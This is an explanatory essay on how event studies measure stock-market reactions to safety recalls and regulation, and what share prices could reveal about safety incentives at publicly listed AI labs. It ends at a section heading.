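# How stock markets price safety regulation, and what that does to the incentives of AI labs

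## What a share price can say about safety

A share is a fraction of a company's ownership, and its price changes when investors revise what they expect the company to earn. They often do so after news about safety, such as when a carmaker recalls a model with faulty brakes, a drug company stops selling a medicine that damages the heart, or a government restricts an online service. Economists use a method called the event study to estimate how much of the price change came from the news. They compare the return shareholders earned around the announcement with the return expected without it, and call the difference the abnormal return.

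Most of this research concerns cars, drugs and other ordinary products. The question now applies to AI because investors can buy shares in companies that build leading models, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and listed in November 2026. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, predicted that if staff at such companies make safety decisions that hurt profits, "the stock price will react", and investors will have reason to press the company. Whether he is right depends on what a share price measures and which kind of safety news investors are reacting to.

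### A claim on future profits

Shareholders own what is left once a company has paid its workers, suppliers, lenders and taxes. They receive some of it soon, as dividends or when the company buys back shares, and the company reinvests the rest in the hope of paying more later. Because later money is worth less than money today, and may never come, investors discount it. In the textbook version the price of a share is

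P = D₁/(1+r) + D₂/(1+r)² + D₃/(1+r)³ + …

where D₁ is the payment per share that investors expect next year, D₂ the payment the year after, and so on, and r is the yearly return they demand for waiting and for bearing the risk.

If investors expect a share to pay $10 a year forever and the discount rate r is 8%, the share is worth $125. A repair campaign that wipes out next year's payment but changes nothing afterwards costs shareholders $10/1.08, or $9.26, so the price falls by 7.4%. A scandal that permanently reduces the company's profits by 7.4% causes the same fall. A 7% drop may therefore reflect either a huge one-time bill or a modest but permanent loss of business, and the price alone does not distinguish them.

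Nearly all of an AI lab's market value comes from profits that investors expect years from now. Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of it a noncash accounting charge, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026). Investors nevertheless valued the company at more than $1 trillion. A rule that slowed its growth could therefore cost them far more than a large fine.

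News moves a share price at once if the market is efficient, meaning that prices quickly take in public information. An efficient market in this sense is different from one that maximizes benefits minus costs, as Econlib, an economics reference site, explains in its entry on the economist Eugene Fama. Prices adjust quickly because traders compete. If they are sure that a $125 share will fall to $116 next week, they sell today until the price reaches $116. Fama and three co-authors tested the idea in 1969 on stock splits, in which a company replaces each share with several smaller ones. They found that prices adjusted quickly, with no slow drift that later traders could profit from.

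A company's share price falls when investors learn of a safety defect, which may be years before the company pays the last repair bill or court award. The price falls only by the part of the loss they had not already expected. If investors thought a recall costing $9 a share was 80% likely, they had already taken $7.20 off the price, and the announcement removes the remaining $1.80.

Share prices can react quickly to news and still be wrong. The economist Robert Shiller showed in the 1980s that they swing more than changes in dividends would justify, as Financial Advisor recounted when he and Fama shared the 2013 Nobel prize with Lars Peter Hansen. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares opened at $111.50 and hovered around $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The company's prospects are unlikely to have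 worsened by 15% in a few hours. An event study measures investors' first estimate of how the news will affect profits, with a good deal of noise.

Even a perfect estimate would measure only the money that shareholders gain or lose. Suppose faulty brakes will do $500 million of harm to drivers and pedestrians, and the courts will make the carmaker pay $100 million of it. A recall that prevents all of the harm costs $200 million. The recall would leave society $300 million better off, but shareholders would lose $100 million because they would pay $200 million to avoid a bill of $100 million. The share price should therefore fall when the company announces the recall. A carmaker's share price can also mislead when sales move to a rival, because the loss to its shareholders is a gain to the rival's. Nor can a share price fall below zero. Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential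 risks to society" from advanced AI, but once the company is worthless, further damage to everyone else cannot lower its share price.

### Kinds of safety action

In a recall, a company repairs, replaces or refunds products it has already sold. Companies start many recalls themselves, though regulators can often force one. A drug withdrawal takes a medicine off the market, so the company loses all future sales of it and also faces claims from past patients. A warning, such as a stronger notice on the label, leaves the product on sale but gives buyers and doctors new information about its risks.

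New medicines in the United States need pre-market approval, which means a company may not sell one until the Food and Drug Administration has judged it safe and effective. If the agency refuses or delays approval, investors lose profits they had already counted on. A fine is money a company pays to the state for breaking a rule. A ban forbids a product, or one use of it, for one company or for all companies.

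In the formula, fines and most recalls reduce the early payments, whereas a withdrawal or a ban ends a whole stream of them. This is one reason a figure from cars may not apply to drugs, and a figure from either may not apply to AI.

### Four events that look alike

Newspapers tend to report all of these under similar headlines, such as "shares fall on safety concerns". What the fall means depends less on the kind of action than on what investors learned from it and whether the company had a choice. The following four situations involve the same carmaker, worth $50 billion.

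In the simplest case, a hazard comes to light. After several crashes, a journalist discovers that the brakes fail in cold weather, and the carmaker's value drops by $4 billion, to $46 billion. Investors are pricing in the cost of repairs, lawsuits and lost customers. They aren't punishing the company for being careful, because it has done nothing careful. If anything, a fall like this rewards care, since a carmaker that stands to lose $4 billion from bad brakes has a reason to spend money on good ones.

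Now suppose the company recalls the cars early, after its own engineers find the fault but before anyone is hurt, and its value drops to $48.5 billion. The drop reflects two pieces of news, that the brakes are faulty and that the company is fixing them, so it doesn't show that caution cost shareholders money. The old value of $50 billion rested on investors not knowing about the fault. Once the fault existed, the managers could either recall the cars, at a cost of $1.5 billion to shareholders, or keep quiet and lose $4 billion if the fault came out anyway. If the chance of it coming out was q, silence would cost shareholders 4q billion dollars on average (ignoring the discount for delay), so the recall is better for them whenever q is above 37.5%. The company's value falls by the same $1.5 billion on the day whether q is 80%, in which case the recall saves shareholders $1.7 billion on average,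 or 20%, in which case it costs them $0.7 billion.

A company may also choose to spend on safety when it knows of no defect. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside the company (Ma, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, 2026). Anthropic had no listed shares yet, but if it had and their price had fallen, the natural reading would be that investors expected the measure to cost more than it would bring back in trust, sales and avoided accidents. Of the four situations, this one comes closest to investors punishing precaution, meaning a costly step taken to lower the chance or size of harm before it occurs. Tallarita also had this situation in mind, since his example was a lab that holds back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. Share-price falls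 after car crashes are therefore poor evidence for his prediction. Even when a lab delays a model voluntarily, a fall in its share price may partly reflect investors' suspicion that its tests found a hazard.

Finally, a rule may bind a whole industry. If the government orders every carmaker to fit a brake sensor that costs $200 a car, no carmaker can undercut its rivals by leaving it out, so all of them can raise their prices and pass some of the cost to buyers. A fall in carmakers' shares measures only the part that stays with shareholders. Shares in a company that already fitted the sensor may even rise, because its competitors lose their cost advantage. The effect is also hard to isolate, because legislators argue over a rule for months and investors adjust a little at each stage.

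The difference between a voluntary step and an industry-wide rule matters for AI because a lab that slows down alone may lose customers to labs that do not. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that the leading companies might be close to a pact to slow AI development, according to another report by the same magazine that Ma cites. Such a pact would fall between a voluntary step and an industry-wide rule, because the labs that signed would share the cost of slowing down but could still lose customers to any that stayed out.

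### The AI labs that investors can buy

From here on, "listed lab" means a developer of leading AI models whose own shares, or whose parent company's shares, trade on a stock exchange. The table shows the listing status of the most relevant developers as of early December 2026.

| Developer | How an ordinary investor can hold it | What else moves that price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind | Shares in its parent, Alphabet | Advertising, cloud computing |
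| Meta | Its own shares | Advertising on social networks |
| xAI | Shares in SpaceX | Rockets, satellite internet, rented computing power |
| Anthropic | Its own shares | Little besides AI |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax | Their own shares, in Hong Kong | Little besides AI |
| Alibaba, maker of the Qwen models | Its own shares | Online shopping, cloud computing |
| OpenAI | Only through partners such as Microsoft and Amazon | Everything else the partner does |
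| Moonshot, maker of the Kimi models | Only through backers such as Alibaba and Tencent | Everything else the backer does |
| DeepSeek | No listed shares of its own | |

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, went public in June 2026 with the AI developer xAI inside it, as Parekh noted in *AI* (2026). Its share price is a particularly unclear guide to AI safety. SpaceX's AI division and its contracts with customers such as Anthropic brought in more than half of its third-quarter revenue, according to The News International's *SpaceX shares fall below IPO price amid AI compute concerns* (2026), and talk of a merger with Tesla was also moving the shares. A restriction on Anthropic might help SpaceX by weakening a competitor, but it might also hurt SpaceX by reducing what Anthropic buys from it.

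Anthropic is a much cleaner case, but its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 and had only eleven trading days through December 4. Zhipu and MiniMax have traded for longer, but that period includes July 2026, when early investors became free to sell, as Chan reported in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end* (2026). A price can drop in such a month without any news about the company's products.

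OpenAI is still private. It filed preliminary papers for a listing in June, NPR reported, but in September Altman ruled out listing in 2026, telling *Fortune* that it would be ill-advised with "everything happening with safety". Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026) gives the new window. Safety may not be the whole explanation. Ma cites a June *New York Times* report that the rise and quick fall of SpaceX's shares was a top consideration. But Altman did connect the delay to shareholders, saying that OpenAI must be able to take decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports that on November 18 he repeated that the company would list one day and gave no date.

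Until then, investors can buy into OpenAI only through companies that own part of it. Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) puts Microsoft's stake at about 27%. 金融界's *据报微软持有OpenAI约27%股份 投资时估值约1350亿美元* (2026) dates that figure to OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025, so later funding rounds may have diluted the stake. Amazon owns roughly 5%, according to a *Financial Times* figure cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

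A safety scandal at an AI lab would have little effect on the share prices of companies with stakes of this size. Suppose OpenAI is worth $1 trillion and a scandal removes a tenth of that. Microsoft's 27% stake would lose $27 billion in value. If Microsoft is worth $3 trillion, its shares should fall by 0.9%, a normal daily move for a large technology company. Amazon would lose $5 billion, which is too little to distinguish from the usual daily changes in its share price.

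Two Chinese developers may join the listed labs soon. Moonshot has filed confidentially in Hong Kong and hopes to raise $3 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot Files Confidential Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Ruberry's *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (2026) reported that it was also considering a second listing in Shanghai. DeepSeek is aiming to list in Shanghai in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest, according to China Money Network's *The Rise of Moonshot AI and DeepSeek in China’s AI IPO Rush* (2026). DeepSeek's commercial investors have no votes and have accepted a five-year ban on selling, so they have few ways to object to how the company weighs safety against profit.

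## Measuring the share-price reaction to a safety action

Suppose another carmaker is worth $50 billion. On a Tuesday afternoon, the safety regulator announces that the company is recalling 2 million cars because their brakes can fail. By Wednesday evening the shares have fallen 6.5%, and newspapers report that the recall has cost shareholders $3.3 billion. That figure doesn't account for what the rest of the market did on those two days or how much the share moves in an ordinary week. An event study takes both into account. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) is the standard guide to carrying one out.

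### Dating the news and choosing the window

The researcher first has to find out when investors could have learned of the recall. The news may have come from the regulator's notice, a company statement or a leaked memo, often before the first newspaper story. In this case the newspapers carried the story on Wednesday, but most of the fall in the share price came on Tuesday, so a researcher who relied on the newspaper date and studied only Wednesday would miss most of the effect.

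The event window is the days over which the researcher measures the reaction. It usually includes at least the day of the announcement, called day 0, and the day after, because companies often release news after the exchange has closed. MacKinlay's example covers 600 quarterly earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. Shares of companies with good news rose an average of 0.97% more on day 0 than the market's movement explained, and another 0.25% the next day.

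A longer window catches leaks and slow reactions, but it also lets in unrelated news. MacKinlay calculated that, with 50 companies and a true effect of 1%, a test detects the effect 94% of the time with daily returns, 35% with weekly returns and 12% with monthly returns. In windows of a year or more, small errors in the estimate of the normal return also add up. In *Econometrics of Event Studies*, Kothari and Warner (2006) counted 565 event studies in five leading journals. They considered short-window methods "relatively straightforward and trouble-free" but saw serious limitations in long-window ones. A two-day window is a sensible choice for the recall.

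### Estimating the normal return

Nobody can observe what the share would have earned without the news, so researchers estimate this normal return from the past, most often with the market model. This is a regression of the share's daily returns on the market's:

Rₜ = α + βMₜ + εₜ

Here Rₜ is the share's return on day t, Mₜ is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500, and εₜ is the part that the market does not explain. β measures how strongly the share responds to the market, and α is its average return on a day when the market does not move. Ordinary least squares gives

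β = Σ(Rₜ − R̄)(Mₜ − M̄) / Σ(Mₜ − M̄)²  and  α = R̄ − βM̄

where R̄ and M̄ are averages over the estimation period. MacKinlay used the 250 trading days, about a year, before the event window. The two periods should not overlap, because the fall itself would then distort the estimate of normal behavior and hide part of the effect. A researcher who suspects leaks can end the estimation period a few weeks earlier.

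Suppose the regression gives α = 0.02% and β = 1.2 for the carmaker. The abnormal return on each day is

ARₜ = Rₜ − (α + βMₜ)

and the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR, is the sum over the event window.

| Day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday (day 0) | −1.00% | −1.18% | −5.90% | −4.72% |
| Wednesday (day +1) | +0.50% | +0.62% | −0.66% | −1.28% |
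| Both days | | | | −6.00% |

The market model is a compromise between simpler and more elaborate benchmarks. The simplest assumes that the share would have earned its own past average. In MacKinlay's earnings example, this led to the same conclusions with less precision, raising the standard error for good-news companies from 0.104% to 0.130%. If a company has traded for less than a year, the researcher can subtract the market's return from the share's, which is the same as setting α to zero and β to one. MacKinlay advised doing this only when necessary, because it can bias the result. Adding factors to the market model, such as an industry index, usually helps little, but it helps more when all the companies studied are in one industry.

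The benchmark matters most when markets are volatile. If the carmaker's true β is 1.5 rather than 1.2, the error is 0.3 percentage points on a day when the market moves 1%, but 1.8 points on a day when it moves 6%. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) gives an example in which this kind of error may have produced a false effect. An earlier study had estimated large gains for companies with ties to Timothy Geithner when news came in November 2008 that he would be nominated as Treasury secretary. The market moved by more than 6% on several of the days studied. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu replaced the usual benchmark with a synthetic control, a portfolio of other shares weighted to match the past returns of the affected ones, the gains disappeared. They found that the old and new methods agree for short windows and events with random timing, which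 probably describes most recalls by a single company.

### Separating the effect from chance

Every share moves each day for reasons that have nothing to do with the event. The standard deviation of the market model's errors measures this noise:

σ = √( Σεₜ² / (n − 2) )

where n is the number of days in the estimation period. Suppose it is 2% for the carmaker. If the errors on different days are independent, the noise over a window of L days has a standard deviation of σ√L. The test statistic is the CAR divided by that amount:

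z = CAR / (σ√L) = −6.00 / (2 × √2) = −2.12

If the recall had no effect, z would lie outside ±1.96 only 5% of the time, which is the usual threshold for calling a result significant. The recall's z is just outside that range, so the result is significant. If the same −6% had been measured over eleven days, z would be −0.90 and the fall would not be significant.

For one company on one day, with σ at 2%, the abnormal return must reach 1.96 × 2%, or about 3.9%, to be statistically significant at the 5% level. This carmaker could therefore lose $1.9 billion in market value in a day without the loss being statistically significant. Moves larger than 3.9% would still occur by chance on about one trading day in twenty, or roughly a dozen times a year. Even if the true effect is 4%, noise will push the estimate below 3.9% almost half the time.

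The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect. The next table gives MacKinlay's figures for power when the standard deviation (σ) is 2%. The last column, calculated from the same assumptions, gives the number of events needed for 80% power, which is about (2.8σ / true effect)².

| True effect | Power with 1 event | Power with 20 events | Events needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
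| 0.5% | 6% | 20% | about 125 |
| 1% | 8% | 61% | about 31 |
| 2% | 17% | 99% | about 8 |

A headline that the market "shrugged off" one company's safety measure is therefore weak evidence that the measure cost shareholders nothing. A 2% loss for a $50 billion company is $1 billion, but a test on a single event would miss it five times out of six. Single-event estimates that do reach significance tend to exaggerate the loss. When the true effect is 2%, an estimate has to be nearly twice as large to pass the threshold, so the cases that attract attention are those in which noise added to the fall. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu treat estimates for single companies as case studies and recommend that academic researchers estimate the average effect over many companies instead.

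### Converting the fall into a residual loss

The researcher converts the CAR into dollars by multiplying it by the company's market value just before the window opened. For the carmaker, 6% of $50 billion is $3 billion.

The next step is to subtract the direct cost, which is what the company pays for repairs, refunds, fines and legal claims. Suppose three-quarters of owners bring in their cars and each repair costs $400, for a total of $600 million. Investors also expect $500 million in legal payments and a $100 million fine. The direct cost is then $1.2 billion, which leaves a residual loss of $1.8 billion. Researchers often interpret this residual as lost reputation or lost future sales, as Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman did in their 1985 study of car and drug recalls. But the residual also includes anything else investors inferred from the news, such as a higher chance that the company's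 other models have defects.

The direct cost should be the amount investors expected on the day, but researchers rarely know it. They use the company's own estimate or the final bill instead, which may be quite different. They should also account for taxes, because repairs and settlements usually reduce taxable profit. At a tax rate of 25%, $1.1 billion of repairs and settlements costs shareholders $825 million. If the fine is not deductible, the total direct cost falls to $925 million and the residual loss rises to about $2.1 billion.

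The noise in the share price is a larger problem. The 95% confidence interval for the CAR runs from −0.5% to −11.5%, a loss of $0.2 billion to $5.8 billion. Subtracting the $1.2 billion direct cost leaves a residual loss that could be anywhere from −$1.0 billion to $4.6 billion. So although the fall is statistically significant, the data do not show that shareholders lost more than the direct cost. Showing that a particular recall cost a company more in reputation than in repairs requires either a very large fall in the share price or evidence from many similar recalls.

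### How estimates go wrong

Other news may arrive on the same day. If the carmaker also cuts its profit forecast on Tuesday, the researcher cannot use daily prices to separate the effect of the forecast from that of the recall. Minute-by-minute prices sometimes make this possible, provided the two announcements came at different times. Otherwise the researcher should drop the event. In a large sample, unrelated good and bad news tends to cancel out, but not if companies routinely announce recalls alongside their quarterly results.

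Leaks show up as a drift in the price before day 0. In MacKinlay's sample, companies with bad earnings news had already lost 0.86% over the 20 trading days before the announcement, more than the 0.68% they lost on the day itself. Starting the window earlier captures such losses but adds noise. Drift doesn't prove there was a leak, because it can also come from a poor benchmark. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu found that shares about to join the S&P 500 no longer showed an apparent rise before the announcement once they used a better benchmark. Some researchers had suspected that the rise came from traders buying early.

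Using rivals as the benchmark distorts the estimate when the event affects them too. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026), in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*, give the example of Intel, whose shares fell sharply in July 2020 after it disclosed delays in its next generation of chips. Shares in its competitor AMD rose. That rise would lift an industry index that includes AMD, making Intel's expected return too high and its abnormal return too negative.

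The estimate for the carmaker's recall could be wrong in the same way. Suppose the regression includes an index of rival carmakers with a coefficient of 0.5. If the rivals rise 2% because investors expect them to win customers, the expected return rises by one percentage point and the measured CAR becomes −7%, which overstates the loss by $0.5 billion. If the rivals instead fall 3% because they buy brakes from the same supplier, the measured CAR becomes −4.5%, which understates the loss. A researcher can check for this by leaving out the affected rivals, or by using only the broad market, and seeing how much the CAR changes.

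Leaving out direct competitors may not be enough when the news concerns AI. Johannesson and colleagues note that shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell when Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work in February 2026. None of these companies would be on an ordinary list of AI labs.

News can also make a share price more volatile, a problem known as event-induced variance. The test above estimates noise from a year of mostly ordinary days. If the standard deviation doubled to 4% while investors reacted to the recall, z would be −1.06 instead of −2.12, and the result would no longer be significant. Researchers studying many events can estimate the noise from how widely the CARs differ between companies, but with a single event they can only check whether the share price kept swinging unusually widely in the days that followed.

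### Rules that investors see coming

In 1981, G. William Schwert of the University of Rochester described how event studies could help economists study regulation, and many researchers have since followed his suggestion, according to Chicago Booth's *How Eugene F. Fama Has Left His Mark on Industrial Organization*. These studies are difficult because investors usually start adjusting the price long before anyone adopts a rule.

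Suppose a rule would change a company's value by Δ, and investors think it has a probability p of passing. Before the decision the share price already includes pΔ. Adoption therefore moves the company's value by only

Δ − pΔ = (1 − p)Δ

and rejection moves it by −pΔ. Imagine that the brake-sensor rule would cost the $50 billion carmaker $2.5 billion and that investors think it is 80% likely to pass. Adoption then removes only $0.5 billion, a fall of 1%, which is lost in the noise. If the legislature unexpectedly rejects the rule, the company's value rises from $48 billion back to $50 billion, or by 4.2%. The surprise defeat of a rule can reveal much more about its cost than its adoption does.

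In *Measuring the Effects of Regulation with Stock Price Data*, Binder (1985) examined 20 major changes in American regulation since 1887, taking announcement dates from standard sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*. Neither daily nor monthly returns were much use for detecting the effects, and investors had generally anticipated the formal announcements. So if a company's share price doesn't move on the day a safety law passes, the law may be harmless to the company, or it may be expensive but already expected by investors.

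Anticipation also makes the measured residual loss too small. If investors had given the brake recall a 40% chance before Tuesday, perhaps because the regulator had opened an investigation, the $3.0 billion fall was only 60% of the full loss of $5.0 billion. Subtracting the whole $1.2 billion direct cost from the partial fall gives a residual of $1.8 billion instead of the correct $3.8 billion.

One remedy is to add up the reactions on every date when the probability changed. For a rule, these dates might include the first draft, a committee vote and the final vote. Katherine Schipper and Rex Thompson tried this in the 1980s for rules on mergers, but their results were largely insignificant. MacKinlay points out that the rules may have had little effect, or the dates may not have been distinct enough. Each extra date also adds noise.

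Another remedy is to follow prices for the whole period of debate. Ellison and Mullin, in *Gradual Incorporation of Information*, found that American drug companies' shares fell 52.3% relative to the market between January 1992 and October 1993, as President Clinton's health care reform took shape. They fitted the prices with isotonic regression, which finds the closest path that never reverses direction, and concluded that most of the fall had come gradually. An event study of one or two announcements would have missed most of it, and an event study of the plan's adoption would have been impossible because Congress never passed it. But over 22 months many other events can move drug companies' shares, and errors in the benchmark build up, so the 52.3% is much less certain than a two-day estimate from a large sample.

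Researchers can also study a surprise event that changes the chances of many rules at once. *Impact of Regulations on Firm Value* uses the 2016 American presidential election. Companies in the most regulated industries earned abnormal returns about 4% higher during the first ten trading days after the vote. The result was unexpected, which largely solves the problem of anticipation. But it also changed the outlook for taxes and trade, so some of the 4% may have nothing to do with regulation.

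Finally, researchers can try to estimate p itself. Borochin, Celik and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying the Heterogeneous Impact of Highly Anticipated Events*, did so with options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a fixed date. Before a decision, a share has two likely future values, one if the rule passes and one if it fails. Option prices and share prices depend in different ways on these two values and the odds between them, so researchers can use both kinds of price to estimate all three. Using data on 100 companies, they estimated that the probability of the American tax cut of 2017 passing was 95% thirty days in advance. They also estimated that the tax cut raised the companies' value by 12.36% in total, compared with 0.68% in an ordinary event study.

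That correction is very sensitive to the estimate of p. If investors' remaining doubt was 10% rather than 5%, the same 0.68% would imply a full effect roughly half as large. Anticipation also makes it harder to tell which companies gained and which lost. In simulations by Borochin and colleagues, the correlation between each company's measured and true effect was 0.89 when investors gave the event a 1% chance, but 0.44 at 80% and 0.20 at 96%.

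### Rules that hit every company on the same day

Averaging over many companies reduces noise only if their errors are largely independent. Twenty recalls in twenty different months come close to that. Twenty carmakers on the day of one new rule do not, because news about steel prices, exchange rates or demand for cars affects them all. If each of N companies has a standard deviation of σ, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ between their abnormal returns, the variance of the average abnormal return is

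(σ² / N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

An ordinary test assumes that the companies' abnormal returns are uncorrelated (ρ = 0). For ten carmakers with σ = 2%, the standard error of the average is then 0.63%. If ρ is 0.3, the standard error is 1.22%, and an average fall of 1.5% has a z of −1.23 rather than −2.37, so it is not significant at the 5% level. In this case, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one about 31% of the time. Adding companies helps very little, because the standard error can never fall below σ√ρ, which is 1.1% here.

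Kothari and Warner describe a simple remedy. The researcher combines the companies into one portfolio, calculates its abnormal return on each of, say, 180 ordinary days, and uses the standard deviation of those returns in the test. That standard deviation already reflects any correlation between the companies' returns. The method still understates the noise if the rule itself makes the shares more volatile. It can also hide a rule's effects if some companies gain and others lose, because the portfolio's return may then be close to zero.

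To avoid that last problem, researchers often ask whether the companies most exposed to a rule fell more than the others. This comparison is even easier to get wrong. *Past is Prologue* (Cohn, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) tests whether companies' returns on three days in 2019 were related to how much the companies invested. These were the days of a tentative trade deal between the United States and China, a British vote on Brexit, and a lunar eclipse. The standard test found a significant relationship on all three days, and on 49% of all trading days that year. On almost any day, some news has different effects on companies that invest heavily and companies that don't.

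In a sample covering 1991 to 2021, Cohn and colleagues found that tests meant to give false alarms 1% of the time produced significant results on up to nearly half of all days, depending on the company characteristic. The rate was still as high as 34% when they clustered the standard errors by industry, a common correction for companies that move together. They recommend running the same regression on many earlier days (they used 199) and calling the event significant only if its result is extreme compared with the results from those days. Only 13% of the papers of this type that they found in the top three finance journals over ten years had done this.

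An industry-wide rule also leaves no unaffected rivals to use as a benchmark. If the researcher adds an index of carmakers to the market model, the index falls because of the rule, and the regression subtracts the effect it is supposed to measure. A broad market index avoids most of this, as long as the regulated industry is a small part of it.

When a study covers several rules, the number of rules matters more than the number of companies. Ten rules that each affect ten carmakers provide closer to ten observations than to a hundred. *Do Cryptocurrency Markets Differentiate Infrastructure from Regulatory Shocks?* (2026) therefore averages the abnormal returns of all the assets in each event and then tests those averages. Some dependence remains when the windows of different events overlap.

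## Comparing shareholders' losses with the cost of a car recall

Carmakers recall vehicles so often that researchers can average over a hundred or more announcements, which removes much of the noise that distorts an estimate for a single company. A 1966 American law requires carmakers to remedy any safety defect they know about, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if they refuse. Marcus and Bromiley (1988) report in *The Rationale for Regulation* that manufacturers started more than 84% of recalls themselves.

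Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), the best-known study of recall announcements, concluded that shareholders lose far more than the company spends on repairs, and that the stock market therefore gives carmakers a strong reason not to sell dangerous cars. Later researchers have disputed how large the loss is, whether it lasts, and whether managers would notice it.

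### The loss around the announcement

Jarrell and Peltzman collected recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler that the *Wall Street Journal* reported between 1967 and 1981. They excluded as trivial any recall of fewer than 50,000 cars for General Motors, 20,000 for Ford or 10,000 for Chrysler, which left 116 recalls. They added up abnormal returns from five trading days before the newspaper story to five days after it. The table gives the results from the version of their paper presented at a Federal Trade Commission conference in 1984. An estimate about twice its standard error is significant at the 5% level.

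| Shares | Recalls | Cumulative abnormal return | Size relative to standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Motors, own recalls | 41 | −0.97% | 1.6 |
| Ford, own recalls | 44 | −2.03% | 3.5 |
| Chrysler, own recalls | 31 | −1.83% | 1.4 |
| All three, own recalls | 116 | −1.60% | 3.4 |
| The two rivals, same days | 116 | −1.01% | 2.5 |

Investors partly expect recalls, so the full loss may be larger than the measured 1.60%. Each company had two or three major recalls a year, or one in about every ten two-week periods. If investors put the chance at 10%, the full loss is 1.60/0.9, or 1.8%. But American carmakers were also losing market share to imports, and their stocks did worse than expected even in periods without a recall. When Jarrell and Peltzman subtracted each company's average abnormal return in those periods, the measured loss fell to 1.38%.

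Almost all of the shareholders' loss comes from the later years. The average loss was 0.55% in 1967–74, which is not statistically significant, and 2.48% in 1975–81. Jarrell and Peltzman attribute much of the difference to the fall in the companies' market value, since the same dollar loss is a larger percentage of a company that is worth less.

They also expected recalls of more cars to cost shareholders more, but they could not find this in the data. The estimated loss to shareholders from each extra car recalled was usually smaller than its standard error, and often negative. They blamed poor measurement, since repairs cost anywhere from $10 to $1,000 a car and the share of owners who responded to a recall notice ranged from about a third to nearly all. Investors may also react mainly to the recall itself, whatever its size.

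### Six, seven or twelve times the direct cost

The average recall cost shareholders $141 million in 1981 dollars and covered 718,000 cars, or $197 a car. The direct cost is harder to find. According to a Cato Institute article, NHTSA had calculated how much its equipment standards added to the price of a car ($839 for the 2001 model year), but nobody had a similar figure for carrying out recalls. Jarrell and Peltzman had one figure from General Motors, which disclosed that it spent $33 million on recalls in 1982, or about $35 a car. Shareholders' losses were therefore 5.6 times the direct cost.

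Later papers give other ratios. Marcus and Bromiley, citing Jarrell and Peltzman's 1985 article, put shareholders' losses at nearly seven times the direct cost of a car recall. Jovanovic's *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (2020) cites the same article for a ratio of twelve and applies it to vehicle makers. That ratio comes from the article's sample of drug recalls, in which companies lost 6.13% of their value on average and the direct cost was 0.53%. Jovanovic also tried a ratio of six, chosen to reflect an average over several papers, including the 1985 article, and it fitted his recall data better. He used six for his main estimate, that reputation accounts for about 8.3% of vehicle makers' value, so the drug figure still influences that estimate.

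The ratio for cars is very uncertain. Gerard Butters of the Federal Trade Commission, who commented on the paper at the conference, put the direct cost at perhaps $50 to $125 a car. Taxes move the ratio in the opposite direction, because at the tax rates of the time a company had to spend nearly $400 before tax to cost its shareholders $200.

| Calculation | Shareholders' loss | Direct cost | Ratio |
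| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cars, General Motors' 1982 spending | $197 a car | $35 a car | 5.6 |
| Cars, the same after allowing for tax | Nearly $400 a car before tax | $35 a car | About 11 |
| Cars, Butters's range of costs | $200 a car | $50–$125 a car | 1.6–4 |
| Drugs | 6.13% of market value | 0.53% of market value | 11.5 |

The loss in dollars is also much less precise than the loss in percent, because a few recalls by General Motors, by far the largest of the three companies, dominate the average. The 95% confidence interval for the average dollar loss runs from about $15 million to $267 million a recall, or $21 to $372 a car. The lower end is below the direct cost of $35 a car, so the average for all three companies does not prove that shareholders lost more than the direct cost. Ford's shareholders lost $227 a car, with an interval of roughly $107 to $347, so they probably did lose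 more than the direct cost if Ford's repairs cost about as much as General Motors'.

Lost sales of the recalled model account for little of the shareholders' losses beyond the cost of the recall. Jarrell and Peltzman cite research showing that sales of a recalled line fell about 5% in the month of the announcement, which they calculate would cost less than $2 million in profit. They suspect a wider loss of goodwill but call its source a mystery.

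Bromiley and Marcus (1989), in *The Deterrent to Dubious Corporate Behavior*, offer an explanation based on investors' expectations rather than customers' reactions. Investors estimate how often a company will have to recall cars, and each new recall raises that estimate. The share price then falls by the cost of this recall plus the expected cost of additional recalls later. Butters doubted that investors could learn so much from one more recall, because many of the defects were trivial. He thought investors might be overreacting.

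### Whether the loss lasts

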